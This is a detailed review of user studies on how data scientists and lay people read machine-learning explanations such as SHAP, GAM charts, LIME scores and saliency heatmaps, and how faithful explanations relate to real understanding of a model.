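Missing values in datasets are often filled with the average. Kaur and colleagues imitated a bad version of this by changing the age to 38, the average, for a tenth of the people who earned over $50,000 and nobody else.

For example, suppose a dataset includes 2,500 people who earn over $50,000, and 250 people who are really 38, of whom 80 are high earners. Changing the ages of 250 other high earners to 38 leaves about 500 people listed as that age, of whom about 330 are high earners. The share of high earners at that age rises from 32% to 66%, so a model trained on the data will learn to associate being 38 with high income.

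The charts showed this as a spike at 38. One participant saw that this age had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, said all was good and gave confidence ratings of 7. The check was bound to agree because it used the same altered data.

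The explanation was faithful here. The model favoured people aged 38, and the chart drew attention to this about as clearly as a chart can. The failure came at the next step, where a reader has to ask whether the model *should* behave this way. Some people did ask, including one respondent to the survey that followed, who had only two months' experience of machine learning and worried that the spike described a specific group of people who would soon be older.

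### Charts with the names rearranged

Kaur and colleagues distributed the survey through company mailing lists and social media. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 as gibberish or copied text, leaving 197. The survey used the same data, models and charts as the first study, but respondents could not explore the data themselves. They saw the output of commands that people in the first study had run.

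The researchers randomly assigned the 197 participants to see either GAM charts or SHAP charts. They also randomly gave 97 of them a manipulated version, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared as the most important. This version is close to a placebo chart, which most user studies lack.

| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Rearranged compared with real charts |
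|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | Higher | No clear difference |
| Confidence in own understanding | Higher | No clear difference |
| Mental workload | Lower | No clear difference |
| Confidence that the explanations are reasonable | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Confidence that the model is reasonable | Lower, but only with rearranged charts | Lower |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No clear difference | No clear difference |

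Reading accuracy was measured with four multiple-choice questions, such as which feature ranked third. Rearranging the names doesn't make a ranking harder to read, so it's unsurprising that accuracy didn't differ. The last two rows are stranger, because people who saw the nonsensical charts had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to put it to use. Across all four groups, about two thirds rated it as more ready than not.

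The rearrangement made the charts wrong but did not change the model, so respondents who judged the model by its accuracy could reasonably stick to that judgement. With about 100 people on each side, the survey would also have missed a small drop in willingness. Still, few respondents voiced any suspicion about the data, the model or the charts, even though the model had learned the spike at 38 in every group.

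Respondents were also much better at reading a ranking than at understanding what it ranked. When asked to explain the score axis in their own words, 5.6% answered correctly for the chart of a single prediction, and 1.9% for each of the two charts that summarise the whole model. Roughly half answered incorrectly, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction, which is like reading the flat's +60 as its price. Most of the rest copied the axis title.

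### Why the charts convinced them

The axes were labeled only "Score" or "Shap value", with no unit. The unit was log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. A score of +1 raises a 50% probability to 73% but a 90% probability only to 96%, so bars of equal length can represent quite different changes in probability. Most of the eleven participants in the first study mentioned some confusion about the values but kept using the charts. The axis ranges also varied between charts, and many participants didn't notice and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

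Some participants relied on a tool's reputation when they did not fully understand its output. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but reasoned that such a popular tool must be showing them for a reason. Another thought a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Popularity was also a common reason for choosing a method in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues.

People also made up stories to fit what they saw. One respondent thought the model was right to favour widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. But an inheritance is wealth, and the model was predicting income. Another, looking at a rearranged chart, gave a sensible account of a married, college-educated man or woman with a full-time job and a high income. People can make up such a story from almost any list of features about a person, so finding one is weak evidence that the list is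 right. Respondents said they would use the same stories to persuade a customer that the model was ready.

Kaur and colleagues call this over-use *misuse*, a term from research on automation. Its counterpart is *disuse*, which they saw in two of the eleven participants. One complained that the GAM software was "not an explanation system" because it drew charts and left the interpretation to the user. The other, who used SHAP, gradually realised that the scores did not mean what they had seemed to. This person wanted to go back and check every answer, asked whether reading the bars required calipers, and came to doubt that the tool added anything. This was arguably the best-informed reaction in the study, but someone who gives up on the charts will also miss the spike at 38.

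### How far the 2020 result reaches

The first study involved eleven people at one company, and both studies used a single dataset on a topic about which people already have opinions. Data scientists might invent fewer stories to explain a chart about protein levels, or they might find it more confusing.

Some of SHAP's difficulty compared with the GAM may come from the more complicated model it was used to explain. Computing SHAP scores for the GAM took too long, so the researchers used SHAP on a different model, which combines many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate (0.904 and 0.907), but the trees let features interact, so two people of the same age can get different scores for age, whereas a GAM gives them the same score. Five of the six researchers also worked at Microsoft Research, which developed the GAM algorithm, according to Microsoft's page for the paper.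 This could have influenced the analysis, but the researchers registered their comparisons in advance, which limits how much.

The biggest gap is that nobody in either study worked without charts. Participants missed most of the faults, but it is unclear whether they would have found more without the charts.

### Working without ready-made charts

Four years later, a second team under the same lead researcher filled that gap. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners the income data, again with the false 38s, and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group got a model with no ready-made explanations, two got static charts, and two got interactive software that let them edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

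| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made charts | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (Microsoft, interactive) | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (Google, interactive) | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Every group with a tool did worse than the group without one and finished in a quarter of the time or less. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute this to *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Users found the interactive tools tiring and rushed through the questions just as fast, though the researchers had hoped that interaction would slow people down and make them think.

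The scores look even worse compared with chance. Each question had five options: the best answer, a plausible answer that also counted as correct, two plausible but wrong answers, and one plainly wrong answer. Blind guessing would therefore score 40%. Over 125 answers, it would produce about 25 best answers, 75 plausible ones and 25 plainly wrong ones. The SHAP group's answers split 32, 69 and 24, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. This makes the split weak evidence that people were drawn to plausible answers in particular. They may just have been clicking through the questions.

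The experiment compares people who were given finished charts with people who had to work to get an explanation, and the work seems to have helped, so the result doesn't show that explanations themselves do harm. The group without charts could open hints, which contained code for ranking the features, a link to software for explaining single predictions and, for one question, the same chart that the other groups saw. They opened about three hints each, against one and a half in the groups with static charts. Many also wrote their own code.

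Two of the earlier findings also changed. The GAM's lead over SHAP shrank to two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. And in 2020, people who were more confident in their understanding read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), while in 2024 more confident people gave slightly worse answers (−0.25). This reversal is probably due to the questions. Those in 2020 were about what a chart showed, and people can tell whether they have found the right bar. The later ones were about what was true of the data and the model, and some doubt helps people answer those.

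### Novices who believe, experts who dismiss

In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were a little more reluctant to deploy the model. In 2024, experience made no difference to whether people satisficed, though it slightly reduced their habit of picking whatever stood out in the chart.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on the *Titanic* passenger list, where the task is to predict who survived. They used a test of AI knowledge and an interview to classify 11 participants as novices and 12 as experts. The novices treated SHAP as the truth about the model and answered from the charts alone. The experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often preferred to write their own code.

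So misuse was typical of the novices and disuse of the experts, and the experts' doubts were often misplaced. Several of them noticed odd patterns that came from the data or the model and took them as evidence against SHAP. Only two correctly blamed the data and the model, and saw that SHAP had helped to expose the problem. The others trusted SHAP too little and missed the same kind of information as the 2020 participants who explained away the spike because they trusted the chart too much.

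Novices answered 81% of the ten questions correctly and experts 74%, with nearly equal confidence. The groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that expertise helped. Everyone in the study, including the "experts", was between 21 and 30. After reading the tutorial, one expert was still unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is not a slope, although a LIME coefficient roughly is.

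Naqvi and colleagues first recruited 400 people with high test scores from public forums, but had to discard that round. In interviews, most turned out to know far less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The two earlier studies also recruited on social media and didn't interview their survey respondents, so some of those respondents may have been less qualified than they claimed. Weaker qualifications can't explain the 59% in the group without charts, because that group came from the same pool. But Kaur co-wrote all three studies, so it would be good for an unrelated team to repeat them.

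Meanwhile, use of the tools has spread. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practices, practitioners used to pass on the standard output of SHAP and LIME but increasingly adapt the explanations to highlight the features that matter most to their audience. This could well make the charts more useful to customers and managers, but it also means a data scientist's misreading can now shape what everyone else sees.

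## What lay people do with a list of feature scores

Some data scientists wrote their own code to check SHAP charts that puzzled them, but lay people can't do that. A private lender or a patient usually sees only the scores for individual predictions, but also wants to know what the model will predict for the next case. To work that out, they have to infer a general rule from a few examples, and people tend to overestimate how well they have done this.

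### Lenders who thought they understood

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to imagine lending money through a website. A table showed 16 loan requests, one per row, with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would default. Cells were coloured by SHAP score: red where a feature raised the risk, blue where it lowered it, and a stronger shade for a larger score. Pointing at a cell showed its score. For one borrower, having three or more dependents took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%. Users could also load other requests, or make one up and see what the model predicted.

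The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on the answer. It used only seven features, but they interacted, so a feature that mattered a lot for one borrower could matter little for another.

Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They explored the table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, predicted its output for some new requests, and then saw how many they got right. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant knowing the effect of each value and how the features interacted. The online group also rated their understanding at the start, when they had seen the model's predictions but no feature scores.

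| Point at which people rated their understanding | With a moderator (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without scores | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Both groups did poorly on the eight questions. The moderated group answered 2.85 correctly on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given about 1.9. By the end, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 online participants rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the scores.

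Chromik and colleagues call this an *illusion of explanatory depth*, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002 for people's tendency to overestimate their understanding of how complex things work. The illusion becomes apparent when people have to explain the thing or use their knowledge of it. People who think they know how a crossbow works, for example, rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it. The effect is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking.

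Psychologists suggest four causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how much they are missing. They also rarely practise explaining complex things. A table of SHAP scores seems especially likely to lead to the second mistake, because it names and scores every feature but doesn't show how the features interact.

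The evidence for an illusion is weaker than the last row of the table suggests. In the original experiments, trying to write an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings. Here that happened only in the moderated group. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their results, and anyone who learns that they got three out of eight answers right will probably think less of their understanding. The online group had also rated itself 4.33 before seeing any scores, so the scores can't have caused most of its confidence. Everyone saw the scores before taking the test, so we don't know whether the scores helped.

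The study gives better evidence that people's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable. The online participants explored the table for 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes for the moderated group, and their predictions were less accurate. But until they saw their results, they rated their own understanding higher than the moderated group did at every step.

### From single cases to rules

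Six of the moderated participants thought aloud while they explored, and their comments suggest where the wrong beliefs came from. They scanned the colours for regularities, and one said they were looking for rules that always apply. Another soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found a case that contradicted this.

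Exceptions like this were useful because people who noticed an unusually strong colour often copied that borrower into the simulator and changed one feature at a time, or compared two borrowers who differed in only a few respects. All six people realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They also remembered only parts of what they had seen. One person noted that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and thought this made no sense, but had missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Others assumed that if two dependents lowered the risk, more dependents would lower it further, and they called the AI illogical when it didn't follow this pattern.

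Lay people could read the individual scores, but they misjudged how far each one applied to other cases, which a score for a single case doesn't show.

### What an explanation leaves unspecified

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mistake directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They distinguish the information an explanation gives from what it leaves *unspecified*, meaning things a reader might want to infer but can't. They recruited 200 people in Britain, nearly four fifths of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

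Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole, a map of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary, a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse a patient's result (a *counterfactual*), and the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree. Each explanation came with two statements to mark as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation.

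One statement the importance chart settled was that the model used all seven features and that glucose mattered most. The chart could not settle whether increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers it. Most people thought the chart did settle this.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settles |
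|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did worse on the open statements. They did best with the counterfactual, where 39% saw that they couldn't infer the answer, but guessing among three options would give 33%. Significantly fewer people saw this with the importance chart and the map, the two explanations that people read best. Many thought the two features on the map must be the most important, although the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

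Reading an explanation correctly didn't keep people from reading too much into it, since those who did well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones. On settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. But on the open statements about the importance chart and the model itself, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who saw that there wasn't one.

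The format may partly explain this. Survey participants may feel that choosing "cannot infer" means giving up, and they chose it fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. Some probably also used what they knew about health. High BMI is a well-known risk factor for diabetes, so they could reasonably guess that a model would treat it as one. But the question was about what the explanation showed, and people who answer from their own knowledge will not notice when a model has learned something different. Inaccurate explanations can't be the cause, because both models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate.

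Xuan and colleagues suggest showing complementary explanations together, such as an importance chart and a counterfactual, but they haven't tested this. Adding plus and minus signs to the importance chart would help only partly, since a positive score for BMI doesn't guarantee that a higher BMI would raise the prediction.

### Inventing reasons for odd features

People also fill gaps when the scores make no sense. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each from customer reviews. Every word was shaded, supposedly to show its importance to a model, but the shading was random. The workers rated how important one word per sentence had been to the model, such as "Don" in "Great Service, Thanks Don", on a scale from 1 to 7.

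Participants only had to read the shading, and their ratings did follow it, but they also rated short words lower and strongly emotional words higher, though neither length nor emotion was relevant. The effect of length is probably visual, since a long word makes a larger patch of colour, and it disappeared when bars replaced the shading. The effect of emotion seems to come from people expecting a program that judges whether a review is positive to rely on emotional words, which alters what they see in the heatmap. A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), found that the words next to the rated one also affect its rating.

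*Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) notes that the workers also made up reasons why the shaded words mattered. When the shading was random, all of these reasons were wrong. But real models also rely on words for reasons that are hard to guess. In models that Qu and colleagues trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, "problems" predicted a positive review and "fit" a negative one. Happy customers write "no more problems", while buyers of car parts expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. The word "minutes" predicted a positive review for car products, which people installed in minutes, and a negative one for pet products, which lasted only minutes.

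Qu and colleagues gave 300 people four such words each. For each word, people said whether it pointed to a positive or a negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether the model should treat it as strong evidence. People who got no help were right about the direction half the time, no better than guessing.

Others got one or two kinds of help. One kind was a pie chart showing how many of the training reviews with that word were positive. Another was sample reviews or a list of common phrases, such as "without any problems" and "problems with". People who saw only the pie chart were much better than people without help at naming the direction, but they were no better at describing a valid situation and didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. The phrases improved people's answers about both the direction and the reasons,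 and people did best when they had the pie chart too.

A signed feature score is similar to the pie chart because it gives a direction without a reason. People may accept that "problems" counts in favour of a product without knowing why, or they may supply their own reason. However, the researchers deliberately chose words that seemed odd, so the study doesn't show how often people encounter such words. Participants' confidence also stayed near the middle of the scale, whereas many of those who misread the importance chart were confident. Perhaps odd features make people more cautious than familiar ones like BMI do, in which case people are most likely to misread the explanations that look most sensible.

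### Four ways to predict a model

These studies show which wrong conclusions people reach, but less about how they reach them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) reconstructed people's reasoning. They began by asking 20 undergraduates to think aloud during forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. In one task, the model used five features to sort wines into Type 1 and Type 2, neutral names that kept people from simply judging the wine's quality. The students saw each wine's features with no scores, with importance scores or with signed scores. The scores appeared as bars without numbers.

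The researchers identified four strategies.

| Strategy | What the person does | Example from the wine task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed few | Picks one or two features that seem to matter and ignores the rest in every case | Vinegar taint decides, so look only at that |
| Matching | Finds the features with the longest bars in this case and recalls past cases with similar values | Alcohol and sulphates were both high last time, and that was Type 2 |
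| Summing | Weighs the bars for one type against the bars for the other | There is more on the Type 1 side |
| Scores as values | Looks for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignores the features' values | If the bar for vinegar taint is longer than the bar for alcohol, it is Type 1 |

The last strategy is the clearest mistake. A long bar for alcohol can mean that the wine has a lot of alcohol or very little, so the length alone doesn't show which type of wine it favours. Someone who always relies on the same few features may predict quite well, but is ignoring the explanation. One student tried to use the importance bars, found that the predictions were sometimes wrong anyway, and stopped using the bars.

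Students interpreted importance scores by matching, by summing, or by treating the scores as values. With signed scores, they all settled on summing. Most looked mainly at the longest bars, and some just counted the bars on each side, but they considered the shorter bars when the two sides looked close.

### What disappears with the signs

Suppose the model gives one wine the following scores, where a plus sign favours Type 2 and a minus sign favours Type 1. For simplicity, the model predicts the type with the larger total.

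| Feature | Signed score | Supporting scores only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sulphates | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sulphur dioxide | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| pH | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vinegar taint | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Two features favour Type 2, with a total of 1.3, and three favour Type 1, with a total of 1.6. The sum is −0.3, so the model predicts Type 1. Someone who adds up all five scores will get this right and see that it was close, but someone who looks only at the longest bar, for alcohol, will wrongly say Type 2.

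This study used importance scores like those in the third column, where scores that support the model's prediction lose their signs and opposing scores become zero. Alcohol had the largest effect on this wine's result, but now appears to have had none. Without the 1.3 on the other side, a narrow decision looks one-sided. The three remaining bars don't show which type they support, so people have to remember this from earlier wines. Someone who wrongly remembers that this much vinegar taint points to Type 2 would count 0.8 for each type.

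Other importance charts show the size of every score and leave out only the signs, as in the last column. Alcohol is included again, but people have to remember the directions of five features, and a single mistake can reverse the answer. Sulphur dioxide has the shortest bar, but if someone gets only its direction wrong, the totals become 1.5 for Type 2 and 1.4 for Type 1.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suspect that heatmap methods which discard negative scores have the same weakness, although they tested only tables.

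### How common each strategy was

In the second part of the study, 335 online participants each worked on one of three datasets: wine quality, personal income or forest type. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted 36 without feedback. The explanation was on screen for half of those 36, except in one group that never saw an explanation. Participants did all of this twice.

The researchers had already excluded another 165 people for failing a short comprehension test. It asked, for example, which two features were most important in a chart, or which two pushed towards Type 2. A third of those who took the test failed to read a simple bar chart right after a tutorial on it. Some were probably careless, and two comparable studies that the researchers cite also excluded around a quarter of their participants. The results therefore describe only people who could read the charts,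 and an ordinary group of customers or patients would probably do worse.

So many people couldn't think aloud, so the researchers turned each strategy into a small program and checked which one best reproduced each person's answers. Three of the four programs work from memory. They estimate the chance that a person will answer "Type 2" for a case $x$ by comparing it with each remembered case $x'$:

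$$P(\text{Type 2})=\frac{\sum_{x'\text{ of Type 2}}S(x,x')}{\sum_{\text{all }x'}S(x,x')},\qquad S(x,x')=\frac{e^{-\alpha\,d(x,x')}}{\sqrt{t}}$$

Here $d$ is how much the two cases differ, $t$ is the time since the person saw the old one, and $\alpha$ is how strongly differences count. Similar and recent cases therefore have the most influence. The three programs differ in what goes into $d$: a fixed few features, the features with the longest bars, or the lengths of the bars themselves. The fourth program adds up the signed scores $a_r$:

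$$P(\text{Type 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\zeta\sum_r a_r}}$$

The larger $\zeta$ is, the more reliably a person follows the sum. The average fitted value was about 2.8. At that value, a reader who sums the scores would have a 30% chance of answering "Type 2" for the wine above, whose sum is −0.3, and so would get this close case right about 70% of the time.

About 14% of participants fitted none of the strategies better than random guessing. The researchers left them out of the comparison of strategies. Among people with importance scores on screen, the shares varied by dataset:

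| Strategy with importance scores | Share of sessions | Rank by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summing | 37–39% | 1 |
| Matching | 18–37% | 2 |
| Scores as values | 3–7% | 3 |
| Fixed few | 22–35% | 4 |

The ranking held for the income and forest data, but matching and treating scores as values did worse on the wine data. Between a fifth and a third of these people seem to have ignored the bars they were shown, and their strategy was the least accurate of the four. Summing was always the best fit when people saw signed scores.

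That unanimity is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitting could only choose among strategies the researchers had already observed and programmed. The programs also had more adjustable settings than the standard machine-learning models they were compared with. They matched people's answers more closely than those models did, but on a measure that penalises extra settings, a small neural network did better for people with signed scores. The think-aloud sessions are stronger evidence for the result, since every student who saw signed scores there summed them.

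### Better predictions, but only with the scores in view

Signed scores clearly helped people predict the model:

| Share of correct predictions | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores on screen | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Importance scores on screen | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Trained with signed scores, now without | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Trained with importance scores, now without | 74% | 59% | 69% |
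| Never saw an explanation | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People with signed scores on screen did 17 to 37 percentage points better than those who had never seen an explanation, and the difference was significant in every dataset. Importance scores made a significant difference only in the income dataset. This is one of the more encouraging results in research on explanations, because most people who passed the screening, given a clear tutorial and five signed bars, worked out a sound way to use them without being taught one.

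Forward simulation with SHAP is a weak test of understanding because people can add up the bars without learning anything about the model. The forest task used SHAP, whose scores add up exactly, and people got 95% right. The other two tasks used LIME, whose scores don't, and people got about 85% right. The models and datasets also differed, so this only suggests that people were adding up the bars.

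The rows without scores on screen are a better test of what people had learned. In the forest task, accuracy fell from 95% to 57% when the signed bars disappeared, which was no better than the accuracy of people who had never seen them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend of lasting learning from both kinds of score. In their detailed results, however, only one of the six comparisons with the group that saw no explanation is significant, the one for importance scores on wine. The no-explanation group had only about 16 people per dataset, if the planned split held, so the study could have missed real benefits, and the 11-point lead on income for people trained with signed scores may well be one of them.

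The researchers also ran the programs as simulated participants to generate predictions for later studies to test. With signed scores on screen, the simulated participants did as well after one practice case as after thirteen, because the summing program doesn't need past cases. This is another sign that accuracy with the bars in view doesn't measure knowledge of the model.

This helps explain why the lenders did so badly. They also had signed scores, and could presumably have added them up, but they were tested on new borrowers whose scores they weren't shown. To answer, they needed a rule for the model as a whole, and they hadn't learned one from a few minutes with a coloured table.

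## Does a more accurate explanation produce more understanding?

Most researchers who develop explanation methods try to make them more faithful, usually assuming that this will help people understand the model better. Testing this assumption requires giving people explanations that differ only in faithfulness. That is hard to do with a real model because nobody knows exactly what determines its output. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI.

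### Moving the heatmap

Each of their curves had 200 points and rose and fell at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere along it. Curves with a peak added belonged to Class A and those with a valley added to Class B, and the simulated AI always gave the right class. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't tell by eye which one had been added. They needed the heatmap, which highlighted a stretch of the curve.

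The researchers randomly divided 200 people with university degrees into four groups. One group saw heatmaps that covered the added bump exactly. The other three groups saw heatmaps shifted to the left or right, so that the highlighting covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the bump and spilled over onto the part of the curve next to it. The colours looked equally convincing in every group. The heatmaps stayed on screen for the 20 practice curves and the 20 test curves.

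| Share of the bump covered | People | Mean accuracy (guessing = .50) | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

More faithful heatmaps helped. People with perfect heatmaps predicted nearly 14 of the 20 curves correctly, while people whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% faithful got about 11. The effects of smaller changes in faithfulness are harder to interpret. The researchers treated two more errors in 20, a drop of .10, as large enough to matter. For each pair of groups, they tested whether prediction accuracy dropped at all and whether they could rule out a drop that large.

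It's unclear whether participants did worse at 85% than at 100%. Their accuracy was .066 lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017, so the true effect could be three more errors in 20 or none at all. Scores varied too much within both groups for 51 people in each to settle the question. This doesn't mean 85% is good enough. Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by as much as 100% and 85% do, so this is the comparison developers would most like to know about.

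When explanation accuracy dropped from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only .019, and the researchers could rule out a drop of .10. They take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanations make no difference. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The same drop in explanation accuracy might well matter in an easier task.

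People may have done so much worse at 70%, even though most of the bump was still highlighted, because the highlighting was no longer centred on it. With a perfect heatmap, people can look at the middle of the highlighted stretch and check whether the curve goes up or down there. At 70%, the highlighting has moved by 9 points, so its middle is only 6 points from the edge of the bump. The middle of the bump is still highlighted, but it is left of the highlighting's centre on some curves and right of it on others, next to random bumps that look just as important.

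### Who learned the rule

The average of .690 describes the people who saw perfect heatmaps poorly, because their scores formed two clusters. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, which someone guessing would do less than once in a hundred attempts. Many of the other 28 stayed near chance. With worse heatmaps, fewer people reached the upper cluster, and at 70% and 55% nobody got more than 15 right. So better heatmaps seem to have helped more people discover the rule, rather than making everyone slightly better at predicting.

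Nobody knows why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. The highlighting looked the same for a peak and a valley, so people had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered. Some may not have looked at the curve. Six people in this group described only the highlighting when asked what the AI had used, much like the students in the wine task who looked only at the bars.

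Only 14 of the 51 named the right pattern. The others mostly mentioned something else, such as the curve's overall trend. Among the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Testing understanding only by asking people to name the pattern would have missed nearly half of those who could predict the AI. It could also have credited people who predicted poorly. At 85%, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern got fewer than 16 curves right. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, since the shape of a curve is hard to put into words and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

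### What the ratings tracked

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including one that they understood how the AI works. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed with it. When the heatmaps were 70% and 55% accurate, 40% and 37% respectively still agreed, although people predicted little better than a coin toss. A researcher with only this questionnaire would have concluded that misplaced heatmaps help more than a third of people understand the AI.

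The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83). Researchers often take this as evidence that a questionnaire is reliable, but a reliable measure of people's impressions may not measure what they can do. With perfect heatmaps, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with participants' accuracy (.28 to .43), but they were almost unrelated to accuracy among the 28 people in that group who predicted less well. In the other three groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. This is a problem for studies that rely on questionnaires, because the researchers usually don't know how faithful their explanations are or which participants have understood them.

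Luck is another reason some of the correlations were low. If everyone had guessed on all 20 curves, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about .11. In the 70% and 55% groups it was .131 and .125, so most of the differences between people in these groups were luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The 85% group gives better evidence against the ratings, because its scores varied a good deal more and most of the ratings still did not track them. With about 50 people per group, though, each correlation could be off by nearly .3 in either direction.

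### Comparing existing methods on images

Earlier studies took heatmaps from existing methods, scored them automatically, and checked whether people did better with the higher-scoring ones. These studies didn't control how faithful the explanations were.

Colin and colleagues had 1,150 people learn to predict the outputs of image classifiers from examples with heatmaps, then tested them on new images without heatmaps. (Baer and colleagues wrongly describe the heatmaps as visible during the test.) One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. After the last round of training, people who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, predicted its output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped people predict a leaf classifier, but none of the six heatmap methods helped with a classifier that confused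 two species of fox.

Colin and colleagues measured each explanation method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest. Methods that scored higher were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. With only six methods per task, the study could easily have missed a modest link between faithfulness and usefulness.

Their explanation for the fox results is that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which property of that part matters. For example, it can highlight an ear without showing whether the classifier relies on how pointed or how broad the ear is. In support, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Baer's participants similarly had to work out what mattered in the highlighted stretch. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not show which property the classifier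 relies on.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) is less relevant to this question than it looks. The study showed 320 lay people an image with a classifier's label and asked whether the label was right. It then compared their accuracy with three measures of how well a heatmap matched a box that humans had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was .22, and most were near zero. But the box marks the object, and the classifier may have relied on something else in the image. A faithful heatmap of the husky classifier would mark the background and score badly. The correlations also covered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so people were right whenever they agreed with it, whatever the heatmap showed.

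*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods using automatic metrics, a user task and questionnaires. In the task, 166 people, mostly IT graduates, each saw heatmaps from one method and estimated how often a classifier recognised a given kind of object. People with Grad-CAM were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, and 21 for LIME. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics. Trust and satisfaction, measured by the questionnaires, didn't differ between the methods, so which method was best depended on the kind of evaluation.

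Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates when a method's heatmaps scored higher on each of three measures of faithfulness. Higher scores on one measure were linked to better estimates for two of the methods, but higher scores on each of the other measures were linked to worse estimates for one method. I would be wary of relying on the individual links, because everyone saw the same 12 kinds of object and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects.

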